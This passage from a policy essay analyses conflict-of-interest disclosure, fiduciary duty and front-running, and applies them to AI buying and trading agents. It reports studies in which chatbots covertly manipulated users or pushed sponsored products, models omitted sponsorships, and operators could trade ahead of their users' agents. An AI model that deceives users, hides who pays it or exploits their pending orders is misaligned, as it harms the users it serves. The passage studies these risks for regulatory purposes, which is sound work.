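Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more, ending up $6.02 below it on average, compared with $3.35 for those who did not know. But disclosure led advisers to raise their suggestions by $4, more than the extra discount of $2.67. With disclosure, estimators earned less and advisers earned more than when the conflict was secret.

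Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers may feel morally licensed to exaggerate once the other person has been warned, and that they may also exaggerate because they expect the other person to discount their advice. A follow-up paper, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), examined both explanations.

A second problem arises on the client's side. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), ran six experiments with 585 pairs of people in Pittsburgh and Durham, North Carolina. One person in each pair chose between two die rolls, each with its own list of prizes, and the other gave advice. Roll A had better prizes, and 98 percent of people in a pilot test preferred it. An adviser with a conflict received a prize only if the chooser took roll B. When disclosure applied, the adviser usually told the chooser about this conflict in a handwritten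 note.

The table shows how many choosers followed a conflicted adviser's recommendation to take the worse roll. The last column gives the result when the researchers changed how the conflict was disclosed or how the choice was made.

| Experiment | No disclosure | Adviser discloses, chooser decides in front of them | Changed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Top prize of $20 | 53% | 81% | |
| 2. Top prize of $50 | 36% | 82% | |
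| 3. Researchers disclose instead | | 84% | 52% |
| 4. Researchers disclose, and the adviser knows | | 92% | 72% |
| 4. Researchers disclose, and the adviser does not know | | 92% | 47% |
| 5. Chooser decides in private | 28% | 88% | 59% |
| 6. Adviser knows more about the prizes | 64% | 87% | |

Disclosure made choosers trust the advice less but follow it more, and they reported more discomfort about refusing and more pressure to help the adviser. Sah and colleagues compare this to meeting a beggar in the street, because the disclosure works as a request for a favour. The effect was weaker when the disclosure came from somebody else, when the adviser did not know about it, when the chooser decided alone, or when the chooser could reconsider afterwards. Even among people who decided in private, 59 percent followed the bad advice with disclosure, compared with 15 percent without it.

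*Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) found in four experiments that after an adviser discloses a conflict, people worry that rejecting the advice will insult the adviser, since the refusal could look like an accusation. *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (Sah, Malaviya and Thompson, 2018) found that a blogger's disclosure could make readers trust the blogger's expertise more, though the effect weakened when readers stopped to think about what the disclosure meant.

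Disclosure has worked better in some other experiments. Church and Kuang found in 2009 that it can reduce bias when clients can punish a dishonest adviser, and Koch and Schmidt found in 2010 that reputation and repeated dealings between the same two people can help. In a 2014 paper, Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict, and disclosure made them more likely to decline it. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, again used jars of coins and gave advisers a reputation to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

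Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that the experiments favourable to disclosure often make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain has an interest in this argument because he co-authored the 2005 study. But it seems right for most financial advice, where a client rarely finds out whether a poor return came from bias or bad luck.

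Some of these effects should be weaker with AI agents. A user can override an agent without disappointing anyone face to face, and few people will feel sorry for a company that loses a $17 fee. A model also has no guilt that disclosure could relieve, although the staff who write its instructions might feel freer to push a product once the conflict is disclosed. The failure to discount advice enough is more likely to carry over because it depends on the listener, who has to guess, even after a disclosure, how much the payment influenced the advice.

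### Field studies of fiduciary duty

The laboratory studies isolate one cause at a time, but participants have only a few dollars at stake. The best evidence on the effects of duties comes from sales of annuities, contracts in which an insurer takes a customer's savings and pays an income later. Insurers pay brokers a commission that varies by product.

Courts in only some states hold brokers to a fiduciary duty. In *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (2019), Vivek Bhattacharya, Gastón Illanes and Manisha Padi compared annuity sales by brokers on either side of borders between states with and without the duty. Registered investment advisers owe the duty everywhere, so the researchers used them to check for other differences between the two sides. The duty raised the risk-adjusted return on the annuities customers bought by about a quarter of a percentage point a year. On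 $100,000 growing at 4 percent, that adds about $3,600 over ten years.

The border design shows the long-run effect of a duty well, because the state rules had been in place for years and people on both sides of a border are much alike. It explains the effect less well, because a duty might improve advice directly or might raise costs until the worst sellers leave. The researchers used an economic model to separate these explanations and found evidence that the duty did constrain bad advice directly. The sales data cannot show how much of the gain came from the duty of loyalty and how much from the duty of care.

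In *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* (2022), Mark Egan, Shan Ge and Johnny Tang studied variable annuities, whose value depends on the investments inside them. They found that insurers tended to pay brokers more for selling the worse ones, and that sales were about five times as sensitive to the broker's financial interest as to the investor's. In 2016 the Labor Department issued a rule that would have made brokers fiduciaries when they advised on retirement accounts. Sales of high-expense variable annuities then fell by 52 percent.

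A before-and-after comparison could have other explanations, since the market for variable annuities was shrinking anyway. The more convincing finding is that sales became more sensitive to expenses and insurers began to offer relatively more low-cost products. Disclosure to individual clients would be less likely to change what insurers offer. Much of the response also came before the rule took full effect, and a federal appeals court struck the rule down in 2018, so the study cannot show whether the improvement would have lasted.

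*The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (2021), by Juhani Linnainmaa, Brian Melzer and Alessandro Previtero, is the main challenge to this line of research. They obtained the trading records of more than 4,000 Canadian advisers and nearly 500,000 of their clients. The clients traded too often, bought funds that had recently done well, and paid for expensive active management. The advisers did the same with their own money. After costs, both groups trailed comparable market benchmarks by about 3 percent a year. Advisers kept investing this way after they left the industry and no longer had clients to impress.

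These advisers recommended funds they were willing to hold themselves, so disclosure would have changed little. A client told about the commission would still have heard a sincere case for the fund. A duty of loyalty that only forbade advisers to put themselves first would not have changed much either. Their clients needed competent advice, which the duty of care covers.

The Canadian records cannot show where advisers' beliefs came from. Firms that rely on commissions may hire people who already favor expensive funds, or train them to. The annuity studies suggest that beliefs don't fully explain bad advice, because American brokers changed what they sold when the law changed. Both sets of findings can be true, since financial incentives cause some bad advice and advisers would give other bad advice without them.

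AI agents seem to have both problems. In the printer audit described earlier, the agent often bought the more expensive printer even when no fee was attached. The run without fees is the closest equivalent to an adviser's personal account, and it is much easier to observe.

*AI Financial Advice* (2026) gives a more favourable picture of what language models recommend when no one has paid for them to favour a product. About half the people in its survey had used the models for financial advice. The advice broadly agreed with life cycle theory, the standard economic account of how people should save and take risks at different ages, and the paper suggests that such advice could help people avoid human advisers' conflicts of interest. But it also found that the advice varied with users' gender, financial literacy and experience of AI, which a disclosure about payments would not reveal. The variation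 arose partly because models responded differently to otherwise identical requests.

*Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (2025) proposes checking that automated advice serves the client by logging the reasons for each recommendation and monitoring the results. Monitoring looks more useful, because a log might contain a plausible reason for recommending every expensive fund, as the Canadian advisers could have given for theirs.

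### Tests of disclosure by AI systems

Salvi and colleagues' eBook experiment included a test of ordinary advertising disclosure. One group received a warning that the chatbot would promote some products and saw a "Sponsored" label beside each one. In that group, 55.5 percent still chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2 percent of people whom the chatbot tried to persuade without disclosure.

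The 5.7-percentage-point difference was not statistically significant. Based on the published standard errors, the true effect could range from a drop of about 12 points to a rise of about 1. The researchers ran the two groups about three weeks apart, so differences between the participants could have slightly affected the result. Even a drop of 12 points would have left nearly half of the people choosing a sponsored book.

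Salvi and colleagues measured the persuasive techniques in each conversation and found almost no difference between the groups with and without the label, so the exaggeration that disclosure caused in human advisers did not appear here. The one exception was that some models presented the sponsorship as a sign that the book was good or relevant, which resembles the effect that Sah found among readers of blogs. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people noticed the labels but did not connect them with the chatbot's arguments. A reader can skip a labelled advertisement on a search page, but in a conversation the same chatbot describes both the sponsored book and its rivals.

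More specific disclosure has done much better. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) asked 488 people to seek advice from a chatbot that was secretly trying to lead them towards a harmful belief. For example, it nudged people who asked about money towards high-risk decisions. About half of the participants saw a warning after the third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, the interface tagged each manipulative reply, and these participants could open it to see the exact phrase, the tactic behind it and the hidden incentive it might serve.

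Without these disclosures, people moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's view on a 100-point scale. With them, they moved 3.3 points, a reduction of 78 percent. The disclosures considerably reduced people's trust in the chatbot's intentions but had a smaller effect on whether they intended to follow its advice. Only 4.6 percent of their messages confronted the chatbot about its motives, and about 40 percent continued the conversation without resistance.

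The two experiments differ in too many ways for the gap between their results to show how much specific disclosure helps. One concerned a choice of novel, where the sponsored books were no worse than the rest, and the other concerned potentially harmful beliefs. Smith and colleagues also had no group that saw only a general warning, so the warning may have produced much of the effect by itself. Still, the result is evidence that people are not helpless against persuasion by a chatbot.

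The interface could identify manipulative replies because the chatbot planned each tactic in advance and the researchers had access to the plan. An operator that wanted to steer its users would be unlikely to share such a plan, and the tactics were hard to identify from the text alone. When two of the researchers tried, they agreed with each other only moderately, and an AI classifier barely agreed with either, scoring between 0.01 and 0.11 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

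Payments are easier to disclose than persuasive tactics. An operator knows from its contracts and invoices which shops pay it and how much. Regulators could require it to disclose this without asking anyone to judge whether a sentence is manipulative.

*FinTrust* (2025), a set of tests of how trustworthy language models are in finance, includes a test for conflicts of interest. It pairs a company whose share price rose with one whose price fell, and the model's instructions mention an ownership interest in one of them. Half of the instructions also require transparency. The model then predicts each price, and a trustworthy model should make the same predictions whichever company it has the interest in. The test is useful for checking whether requiring openness also makes the advice less biased. Its results need careful reading because an unbiased model can still predict the prices wrongly.

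### Disclosure that software can read

All of the human evidence depends on someone reading the disclosure before deciding. An agent with permission to buy may remove that step, which is the main reason Genasci Smith and colleagues consider disclosure insufficient.

Software could read disclosures for the user if operators attached a small record to every transaction in a standard format. For the purchase of printer B, the record might show a $17 fee from the seller, a $6 fee on the cheaper printer A, and the number of shops the agent left out because they paid nothing. The operator should generate this record from its contracts using ordinary software rather than the language model, since several models in the flight-booking tests failed to mention a sponsorship most of the time.

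The closest evidence on whether agents would use such a record comes from Allouah and colleagues, who showed shopping agents the same products on a web page and as a plain list of structured data. With the list, the agents were still less likely to choose products tagged "Sponsored" and more likely to choose those with the shop's "Overall Pick" badge. Models can therefore take account of a disclosure that no person sees, without being specifically told to.

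The "Sponsored" tag had only a small effect, though. On the web page, moving a product to the top row multiplied the odds that Claude Sonnet 4 would choose it by about 3.4. Adding the tag reduced that to about 3.0. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 2.8 and 2.2. The tag also didn't state the size of the fee, so an agent could not distinguish a fee of 50 cents from one of $17. Instructions might help. When Allouah and colleagues told the agents to prioritize price and ignore position, the agents became more sensitive to price and less influenced by the badge. Nobody seems to have tested how agents respond to the size of a fee.

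A second agent could use the record better if it worked for the user and received nothing from the shops. Before each purchase, it would read the record, search for equivalent products, and stop the order if it found a cheaper one. In the audit with 420 purchases of printer B per thousand requests, each purchase costs the user $20 too much, for an average loss of $8.40 per request. If the second agent caught 80 percent of these purchases, it would save users $6.72 per request. A ban on the fee would save $2.40, as calculated earlier.

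The 80 percent figure is an assumption, and there are reasons to expect a lower one. Two agents built on similar models may make the same mistakes. If the same operator runs both agents, the second has the same conflict of interest as the first. The second agent also needs its own information about the market, because a list of fees cannot reveal a cheaper shop that the first agent never visited. Simpler measures can work in some cases. Maier and colleagues tested one, a request for a neutral table, but they single out harmful sponsored products, such as payday loans, as an exception it does not fix.

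Records attached to each transaction could be useful even if most users never set up a second agent. A regulator could collect millions of them and look for operators whose agents buy more from shops that pay the operator more. If the records were public, journalists and rival companies could do the same, and an operator that expected this might turn down a fee to avoid embarrassment. In the 2014 experiment, advisers turned down conflicts they would have had to disclose, which gives some support to this idea. But an operator could leave things out of the records. A false record would probably count as deception under consumer law, but someone would have to discover it first.

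### A test that could decide between them

For now, the evidence favours a duty of loyalty for agents that buy without asking the user. Labels have done little to protect users from a persuasive chatbot, and the more successful interface relied on information that a disloyal operator would withhold. Duties, by contrast, have improved what brokers sell. A disclosure record would still be worth requiring because it would help a regulator enforce the duty. The case for a duty is weaker for agents that only recommend, since the user can still compare the options, and weaker still for small purchases, where enforcement could cost more than the harm it prevents.

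An experiment on real purchases could change this assessment. An operator would randomly assign users to three groups and give them all the same independent second agent. In the first group, shops would pay fees as usual and the second agent would have no information about them. In the second, shops would pay the same fees, but the second agent would receive a full record of them. In the third, shops would pay no fees, which is roughly what a well-enforced duty of loyalty should achieve.

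Suppose the first group paid $2.40 more per purchase than the third. If the second group paid only about 20 cents more than the third, disclosure would have removed over 90 percent of the harm while leaving operators free to earn fees, and the case for a duty would be much weaker. If the second group paid $2 more, disclosure would have achieved very little and a duty would be hard to avoid. With the printer prices used here, measuring the difference between the second and third groups to within 20 cents would take roughly 16,000 users in each group, a small number for a large shopping service.

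The result would also depend on how many people outside the experiment had a second agent. If one user in four had one, and it worked perfectly, the average loss across all users would fall only from $2.40 to $1.80. Disclosure would then protect only the careful users who had a second agent, unless the law required every buying agent to come with an independent checker. The test should also run for about a year, to give operators time to look for ways of influencing users that the record did not cover, such as one-sided questions or a shorter list of shops.

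## Trading ahead of one's own advice

An operator can profit at its users' expense without taking a fee from any shop or fund. An operator that knows its agents are about to buy a share for thousands of people can buy it first, then sell after their orders have raised the price. Lawyers call this scalping when someone profits from the effect of their own recommendation, and front-running when they trade on knowledge of a customer's pending order. Days can pass between a human adviser's recommendation and the order, but an AI agent can place the order within seconds of choosing the share, so a single purchase by its operator could be both scalping and front-running.

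### SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau

The leading case on scalping is the 1963 decision in which the U.S. Supreme Court recognized advisers' fiduciary duty. Capital Gains Research Bureau, a registered investment adviser, mailed a monthly report to about 5,000 subscribers, who paid $18 a year. On six occasions between March and November 1960, the firm bought a stock shortly before recommending it as a long-term investment. Each time, the stock's price and trading volume rose within a few days of the report, and the firm sold at a profit. It did not tell subscribers about these trades.

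The most profitable trade was in United Fruit. The firm bought the shares in mid-May for between $21.25 and $22.13, recommended them on 27 May, and sold them in early June for between $23.63 and $24.50, making $10,725. In a seventh trade, it bet against Chock Full O'Nuts and then told subscribers that the shares were overpriced. By the SEC's figures, some of which the firm disputed, the seven trades made $19,674. The firm grossed about $570,000 a year from publishing.

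The SEC asked only for an injunction that would make the firm disclose such trades in future reports, not for a ban on them or compensation for anyone. Two lower courts still refused, because the SEC had not shown that the firm meant to injure its subscribers or that any subscriber had lost money. The appeals court, which divided 5 to 4, wanted evidence of something like a false statement, unsound advice or a bribe.

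The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, starting from the purpose of the 1940 Act. Congress had wanted "to eliminate, or at least to expose, all conflicts of interest" that might bias an adviser, consciously or unconsciously. The SEC study that led to the Act had quoted an adviser who thought subconscious motives were the larger problem. If the SEC had to prove a deliberate plan to injure clients, the Act would not cover most of what worried Congress.

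The Court also relied on the type of lawsuit. Someone who sues for damages over an ordinary sale has to prove intent and injury. But courts had long defined fraud more broadly when issuing orders such as injunctions, and when the defendant was a fiduciary, who has to volunteer important facts. Requiring disclosure was a mild remedy that did not need proof of intent or injury.

Finally, the Court explained that subscribers needed the information because a firm that trades on the effect of its own recommendations has a reason to pick shares that will jump when 5,000 people read about them, while its subscribers want shares that will gain value for years. The firm said it had honestly believed in its advice. The Court did not find otherwise, but it held that honest belief was no defence because nobody can reliably separate an adviser's motives.

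Justice Harlan, dissenting, saw no evidence that the advice was insincere, and thought profits of under $20,000 were too small for a firm of that size to suggest bias. He also pointed out that Congress had put an express ban on misleading omissions in the Securities Act of 1933 but not in the 1940 Act. The majority answered that by 1940 courts already treated concealment as a type of fraud. Harlan may have been right about this firm's motives, but his approach would have required the SEC to prove an adviser's motives in every case.

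As far as this decision was concerned, an adviser who fully disclosed scalping could have continued it. The Court mentioned the view that advisers should never trade in shares their clients are interested in, but said it did not need to go that far.

In June 2026 the Supreme Court removed a similar obstacle to recovering the profits from such schemes in *Sripetch v. SEC* (Paul, Weiss, *Supreme Court Decides SEC May Obtain Disgorgement Without Showing Investor Loss*, 2026). According to the SEC, Ongkaruck Sripetch and others obtained shares in very small companies, paid for promotions that did not reveal who had funded them or that the funder planned to sell, and sold when the price rose. Sripetch argued that the SEC could not take his profits without identifying investors who had lost money. The Court unanimously disagreed, because this remedy, called disgorgement, depends on what the wrongdoer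 gained. The ruling could help the SEC in a case about AI agents, where many thousands of users might each lose a dollar or two.

### Rules on who may trade when

FINRA's rules for brokers go further than *Capital Gains* and prohibit several kinds of trading ahead. *5270. Front Running of Block Transactions* covers large orders, generally 10,000 shares or more. A broker who has non-public knowledge of an imminent block trade may not trade that share, or options and other instruments tied to it, until the whole block is complete and public or the information is out of date. The rule also covers accounts the broker manages and customers the broker has tipped off. It protects the customer placing the large order from a price move before the order is filled.

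Brokers can break this rule without trading for themselves. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Suspends Broker for Sharing Block Trade Information* describes a broker who told other customers about upcoming block trades. Those customers placed 111 orders ahead of the blocks, and the broker earned $127,549 in commissions on those orders. FINRA found that eleven institutional customers had received worse prices 35 times, which cost them about $71,000 in total. The firm reimbursed them, and the broker accepted an 18-month suspension.

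FINRA's *5280. Trading Ahead of Research Reports* covers conduct much like that of Capital Gains Research Bureau. A brokerage may not adjust its own holding of a share because it knows what an unpublished research report will conclude or when it will appear. It must also restrict the information that passes from its researchers to its traders. Without this rule, a brokerage could buy shares before publishing a favourable report and then sell them to its own readers at the higher price. Disclosure could have excused Capital Gains' conduct, but it does not excuse trading that breaks this rule.

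FINRA's *5320. Prohibition Against Trading Ahead of Customer Orders* stops a broker from taking a good price for itself while a smaller customer order waits. Suppose a customer has a pending order to buy 100 shares at up to $10 each. If the broker buys 100 shares for itself at $9.98, it must immediately fill the customer's order at $9.98 or less. The broker must also have a written method for deciding which pending orders go first, and apply it consistently. Large customers can receive less protection if the broker tells them so and they do not ask for more.

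Individual employees can also trade ahead of clients. The SEC's *Investment Adviser Codes of Ethics* (2004) adopted Rule 204A-1, which requires every registered adviser to have a code of ethics for its staff. Employees who can see clients' trades or unpublished recommendations must report their own holdings when they gain that access and every year after that, and their trades within 30 days of the end of each quarter. They need advance approval only for initial public offerings and private placements, where their purchase might take an opportunity that the adviser should have offered to clients. The SEC suggested but did not require further measures, such as advance approval for all personal trades and blackout periods around clients' trades.

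The SEC still relies on this rule. When it proposed to rescind its restrictions on advisers' political contributions, it named codes of ethics among the protections that would remain, according to Morgan Lewis' *SEC Proposes to Rescind Pay to Play Rule for Investment Advisers* (2026).

For principal trades, section 206(3) of the 1940 Act requires the adviser to tell the client in writing that it is on the other side of the trade and to obtain the client's consent. Congress was worried about price manipulation and about advisers moving unwanted securities into clients' accounts. The SEC (1998) interpreted this section to allow advisers to obtain consent after agreeing the trade but before settlement, when the shares and money change hands. The client must still be free to refuse. Most US share trades now settle one business day after they are agreed, so an adviser who waits until then has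 about a day to obtain consent.

Brokers and asset managers want to replace consent to each trade with a single advance consent that the client could revoke at any time. SIFMA's *Request for Regulatory Relief for Principal Transactions by Investment Advisers* (2025) argues that markets are far more transparent than in 1940 and that asking about every trade is a burden with no clear benefit. This is probably right for widely traded shares, because a client can check the price in seconds. The argument is weaker for rarely traded securities, which are also the ones an adviser is most likely to want to get rid of.

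### Buying ahead of 50,000 users

Suppose an agent has decided to buy ten shares of a little-known company for each of its 50,000 users, or 500,000 shares in all. The share price starts at $10, rises one cent for every 5,000 shares bought, and falls one cent for every 5,000 sold. Nobody else trades, and there are no fees. The agent's operator buys 50,000 shares for itself before the agent places any orders, and sells them as soon as the last user's order is complete.

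| | Operator does not trade | Operator buys first |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's average purchase price | | $10.05 |
| Price when users start buying | $10.00 | $10.10 |
| Price when users finish buying | $11.00 | $11.10 |
| Users' average price | $10.50 | $10.60 |
| Average cost of ten shares | $105 | $106 |
| Operator's average sale price | | $11.05 |
| Operator's gain | $0 | $50,000 |
| Final share price | $11.00 | $11.00 |

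The operator makes $50,000 on an outlay of about $500,000, and each user loses $1 on average. The users' total loss is also $50,000, and under these assumptions the two amounts are always equal. If each share bought raises the price by *c* dollars, the operator buys *q* shares and the users buy *Q*, then

operator's gain = users' loss = *c* × *q* × *Q*.

The operator's purchase raises the price of each of the users' *Q* shares by *cq*, and the users' purchases raise the value of each of the operator's *q* shares by *cQ*. With *c* at $0.000002, the users' total extra cost and the operator's total gain are both $50,000.

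For a share such as Apple, *c* would be so small that the operator would earn almost nothing. Real prices also do not move in such a straight line. If the price fell back before the operator finished selling, the operator would earn less than the users lost and could even lose money.

A user would have little chance of noticing the operator's trade. Someone who paid $106 for ten shares could see that the price had risen, but it would have risen anyway because 50,000 agents were buying. Their buying costs the average user $5 relative to the starting price, five times as much as the operator's trade does. A user's place in the queue matters even more, since without the operator's trade the first user pays about $100 for ten shares and the last pays about $110.

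### Which rules would apply

If the operator were a broker already holding the users' orders, Rule 5320 would remove its profit by requiring it to pass its 50,000 shares on to users at the price it had paid or better. But the rule applies only once the broker has accepted an order, so it would not cover an operator that bought after its agent had chosen the share but before the agent had sent any orders.

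Rule 5270 might cover that gap, because it applies to trades that are about to be agreed. But it was written for blocks, and 50,000 separate orders for ten shares each are not clearly a block. They would look much more like one if the operator combined them into a single order for 500,000 shares. FINRA adds that trading ahead of smaller orders may break other rules, including its general standard of fair dealing, so a broker would take a considerable legal risk either way.

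If the operator were an investment adviser, *Capital Gains* would apply directly. The agent's choice would be the operator's recommendation, and the operator would have traded to profit from its effect. But disclosure would protect users less than it could have protected the newsletter's subscribers. A subscriber who learned that the publisher had just bought United Fruit could wait a few weeks before deciding, while a user whose agent buys without asking would learn of the operator's trade only afterwards, if at all. FINRA's outright ban is therefore the better model for agents that buy without asking.

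An operator that was neither a broker nor an adviser would be the hardest to hold liable for trading ahead of its own advice. FINRA's rules would not bind it. Insider-trading law can apply to someone who misuses confidential information in breach of a duty to the person it came from. But a court would first have to decide that the operator owed its users such a duty, and its terms of service would probably disclaim one.

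### What an operator knows before anyone trades

A broker usually learns what a customer wants when the order arrives. The operator of an AI agent can learn it much earlier, when the customer asks whether a company is a good investment or how three funds compare. The operator also knows about instructions that have not yet taken effect. If 50,000 users have told their agents to buy a stock when it falls to $9.50, the operator knows that a lot of buying is waiting at that price. When users connect an outside chatbot to a brokerage, the chatbot's company may have this information before the broker does, and may have it for customers of several brokers.

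The operator could also sell what it knows about users' upcoming trades. A trading firm could act on the news that agents were about to buy 500,000 shares of a particular company without knowing any user's name. Removing personal details from the data would therefore protect users' privacy but not the price they pay. The Stanford proposal and the AI AGENT Act would do more, since they restrict what operators can do with information from users' tasks.

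There appears to be no public case of an AI agent's operator trading ahead of its users or selling information about their pending orders. The documented cases involve newsletters, promoters and brokers. Many operators have no trading desk, so to profit this way they would have to set one up or find a buyer for the information. The risk from employees is more immediate. An engineer who can read users' requests could buy a share through a personal account before the users do, and the operator might never find out. Rule 204A-1 requires a registered adviser's technical staff to report their personal trades if their work gives them access to clients' trades, so it would cover this engineer at a registered adviser but not at an unregistered chatbot company.

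Selling from the operator's own inventory is more likely to come up in ordinary business. A user who asks for $200 of a company's stock will usually need a fraction of a share, and exchanges do not trade fractions. SIFMA notes that firms often have to supply these fractions themselves, which makes the sale a principal trade. In 2016, SEC staff gave J.P. Morgan Securities some relief from section 206(3) for this purpose. The section applies to a broker only if it is also acting as the customer's adviser, so if the SEC decided that Robinhood's in-app agents gave investment advice, Robinhood might need consent for many small orders that it can now fill without asking.

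One consent in advance would probably be enough for fractions of a widely traded share, as long as the operator charged the current market price. Consent to each trade is still useful if the operator can choose what the agent buys. In the example, the operator could sell its 50,000 shares directly to the last 5,000 users at $11 each and make $47,500. An operator could also use its agents to get rid of a holding that nobody else wanted. The consent should come from the user, since an agent run by the same operator could just approve the sale.

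### When the user is buying goods

Buying ahead works with shares because the users' own orders raise the price. Orders for most goods don't have this effect. If 50,000 agents order the same batteries, the manufacturer can make more, and an operator that had stocked up would have to sell its batteries at the usual price. The tactic could work for things in fixed supply, such as concert tickets. An operator that knew 5,000 users wanted tickets to a show with 2,000 seats could buy the seats first and resell them.

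Something similar has happened with internet addresses. In January 2008, customers of Network Solutions, which registers domain names, noticed that it was reserving names they had only searched for. For the next four days, they could buy the name from Network Solutions but not from its cheaper competitors. The company said it was protecting customers from speculators who might take the names. Whatever its motive, it used its knowledge of what people intended to buy to limit where they could buy it.

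A more common risk is that the seller learns how much the user is willing to pay. Suppose a user tells an agent to buy a particular used camera for no more than $400, and the seller would accept $340. If neither side knows the other's limit, they might settle on about $360. A seller who has seen the user's limit can hold out for $395, which costs the user an extra $35. The operator gains only if the seller pays for the information or if the operator earns a percentage of the price.

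This is closer to a real estate agent telling the seller how high the buyer will go than to trading ahead, because nobody buys anything first and no other customer's price changes. The seller's advantage also depends on competition, since knowing the $400 limit is worth little if the agent can find the same camera elsewhere for $350. But agents do not always look elsewhere, and in Microsoft's simulated market, described earlier, they tended to accept the first offer they received.

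A shop with fixed prices can use the same information to withhold a discount from someone who seems ready to pay in full. US law generally allows shops to charge customers different prices. In January 2025, FTC staff reported that companies offered retailers tools for setting prices with personal data, such as a shopper's location and browsing history. The report does not show that any AI agent has passed its user's spending limit to a shop.

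FINRA's rules on the order of trades are therefore of little use to most shoppers, but the duty of confidentiality behind them carries over. An agent should not reveal its user's price limit to a seller unless the user has agreed, and an operator should not sell that information. A shop has to know which product the agent wants and that payment will arrive, but not that the user would have paid $50 more.

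### Pending trades on blockchains

Blockchains show what happens when others can see orders before they go through. On Ethereum, one of the largest, a trade normally waits in a public queue until someone includes it in the next block of transactions. Whoever assembles the block can choose the order of its trades. Other traders run bots that watch the queue and pay to place their own trades in a particular position. In 2019, computer scientists led by Philip Daian documented bots competing for position.

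In a sandwich attack, a bot buys just before a user's purchase and sells just after it. The user's trade usually includes the worst price the user will accept, so the bot can see how far it can push the price, as in the camera example. If someone is spending $10,000 and will accept a price up to 1 percent worse than the current one, the bot can buy until the price has risen by nearly that much, let the user's trade go through, and then sell. The user loses up to about $100.

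The operator of an AI agent would be in a stronger position than these bots in some respects. It would not have to compete to see the orders or pay for a place in the queue. It might also be able to influence what users buy, which a sandwich bot cannot do. But an operator that is a known company has customers and a reputation to lose, unlike most bots, which are anonymous.

Evidence is also much easier to find on a blockchain, because the completed trades and their order are public. Researchers can search the record for a purchase and a sale, one on each side of a user's trade, and estimate the user's loss. An operator's queue is private, so the absence of known cases among AI agents is only weak evidence that the practice is rare.

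Blockchain users have tried two main defences. Some send their trades through private channels, which hides the trades from the bots but requires users to trust whoever runs the channel. Users of AI agents already depend on an operator in this way. Others use services that collect trades over a short period and execute all trades in the same asset at one price, so being earlier in the batch gives no advantage. Batching could work for AI agents too.

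### Information barriers, fair ordering and logs

An information barrier keeps people who know about customers' orders away from people who could trade on them. FINRA lets one trading desk at a brokerage keep trading while another holds a customer's order, provided that effective controls prevent the first desk from learning about the order. An operator could similarly prevent its investment, advertising and sales staff from seeing users' requests.

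AI creates a new way around this barrier, because an operator might train a model on users' conversations and then use it for its own trading. Even if no employee passed on a secret, the model could have learned which shares its users' agents tend to buy and when. The barrier would need to cover training data and stored memory as well as staff. Small companies may find even the traditional version difficult. The SEC dropped a proposal to require it in codes of ethics after commenters noted that separating employees might be impractical, particularly in smaller firms with limited office space. It would be simpler to ban these companies from trading for themselves in anything their agents can buy.

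A barrier does not determine whose order goes first. Rule 5320 requires a written method for this, but the method applies only once the broker has received the orders. With AI agents, the operator's computers may decide which agent runs first, and therefore which order arrives first. An operator could run the agents of subscribers to its most expensive plan first and still comply with a rule that orders be handled as they arrive. A fair method would also have to cover how the operator schedules the agents.

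In the example, a user could save up to $10 by going first. The operator could randomize the sequence each time, which would be fair over many trades, but a user could still be unlucky on a large purchase. Or it could pool the orders and charge everyone the average price, as advisers often do, so that each user paid $105 for ten shares. Pooling would not stop the operator from buying first and adding $1 to that price. But it would turn 50,000 small orders into one large block, which would bring the purchase much more clearly under Rule 5270 if the operator were a broker.

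Logs are the main way to check that an operator follows such rules. They would need to record when the user made the request, when the agent chose the share, when it placed the order, and who or what had access to the information in between. The same logs would also need to include trades by the operator and its staff, with accurate times. The SEC already tells advisers to look for large differences in performance between employees' personal trades and clients' trades.

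An inspector could run a similar test on an operator. Suppose the operator bought shares in 200 companies in a month. Its users' agents bought shares in 120 of those companies in the hour after the operator did, and in 40 in the hour before. If the operator and the agents were trading independently, the two numbers should be roughly equal. A gap this large would justify an investigation, although the operator might just have reacted faster to the same news. The access records could help settle this by showing whether the operator's trading system had read the users' requests.

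Existing records cover only part of this. The Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that regulators use to follow orders in US shares and options, begins with the order, so it leaves out any earlier conversation between a user and an agent. Proskauer's *SEC 2026 Agenda Key Takeaways for Investment Advisers and Investment Companies* (2026) lists an SEC review of the audit trail and possible changes to the record-keeping rules for advisers and brokers. The adviser rule dates from 1961, and much of the industry wants it to cover fewer kinds of message. If the SEC narrows the rule without considering AI agents, an adviser might be free to delete the user requests that would show what it knew before it traded.

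## Waiting periods and approval before an agent acts

Logs can reveal that an operator traded ahead of its users, but only afterwards. Securities law also uses delays, so that private knowledge has lost most of its value by the time anyone can trade on it. Consumer law uses delays to give buyers time to change their minds. The effect of delaying an AI agent depends on who has to wait. Making an operator wait a week before trading for itself doesn't hurt its users, but a user who has to wait a week for a purchase might no longer have a reason to buy.

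### Delays on people with private knowledge

Company executives often know things that investors don't, which makes it hard for them to sell their own shares legally. SEC Rule 10b5-1 gives them a defence against insider-trading charges if they set up a written trading plan while they have no inside information and then leave it alone. Until the SEC amended the rule in December 2022, an executive could adopt a plan and start selling almost immediately. Directors and officers must now wait until 90 days after adopting the plan or two business days after the company reports results for the quarter in which they adopted it, whichever is later, up to 120 days (*Rule 10b5-1*, 2022). Other investors must wait 30 days, and the SEC dropped a proposed delay for companies trading their own shares (Proskauer). The delay lets the public see the company's next periodic report before the insider trades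 (CAalley, *SEC Changes Rules to Address Opportunistic Trading by Insiders*).

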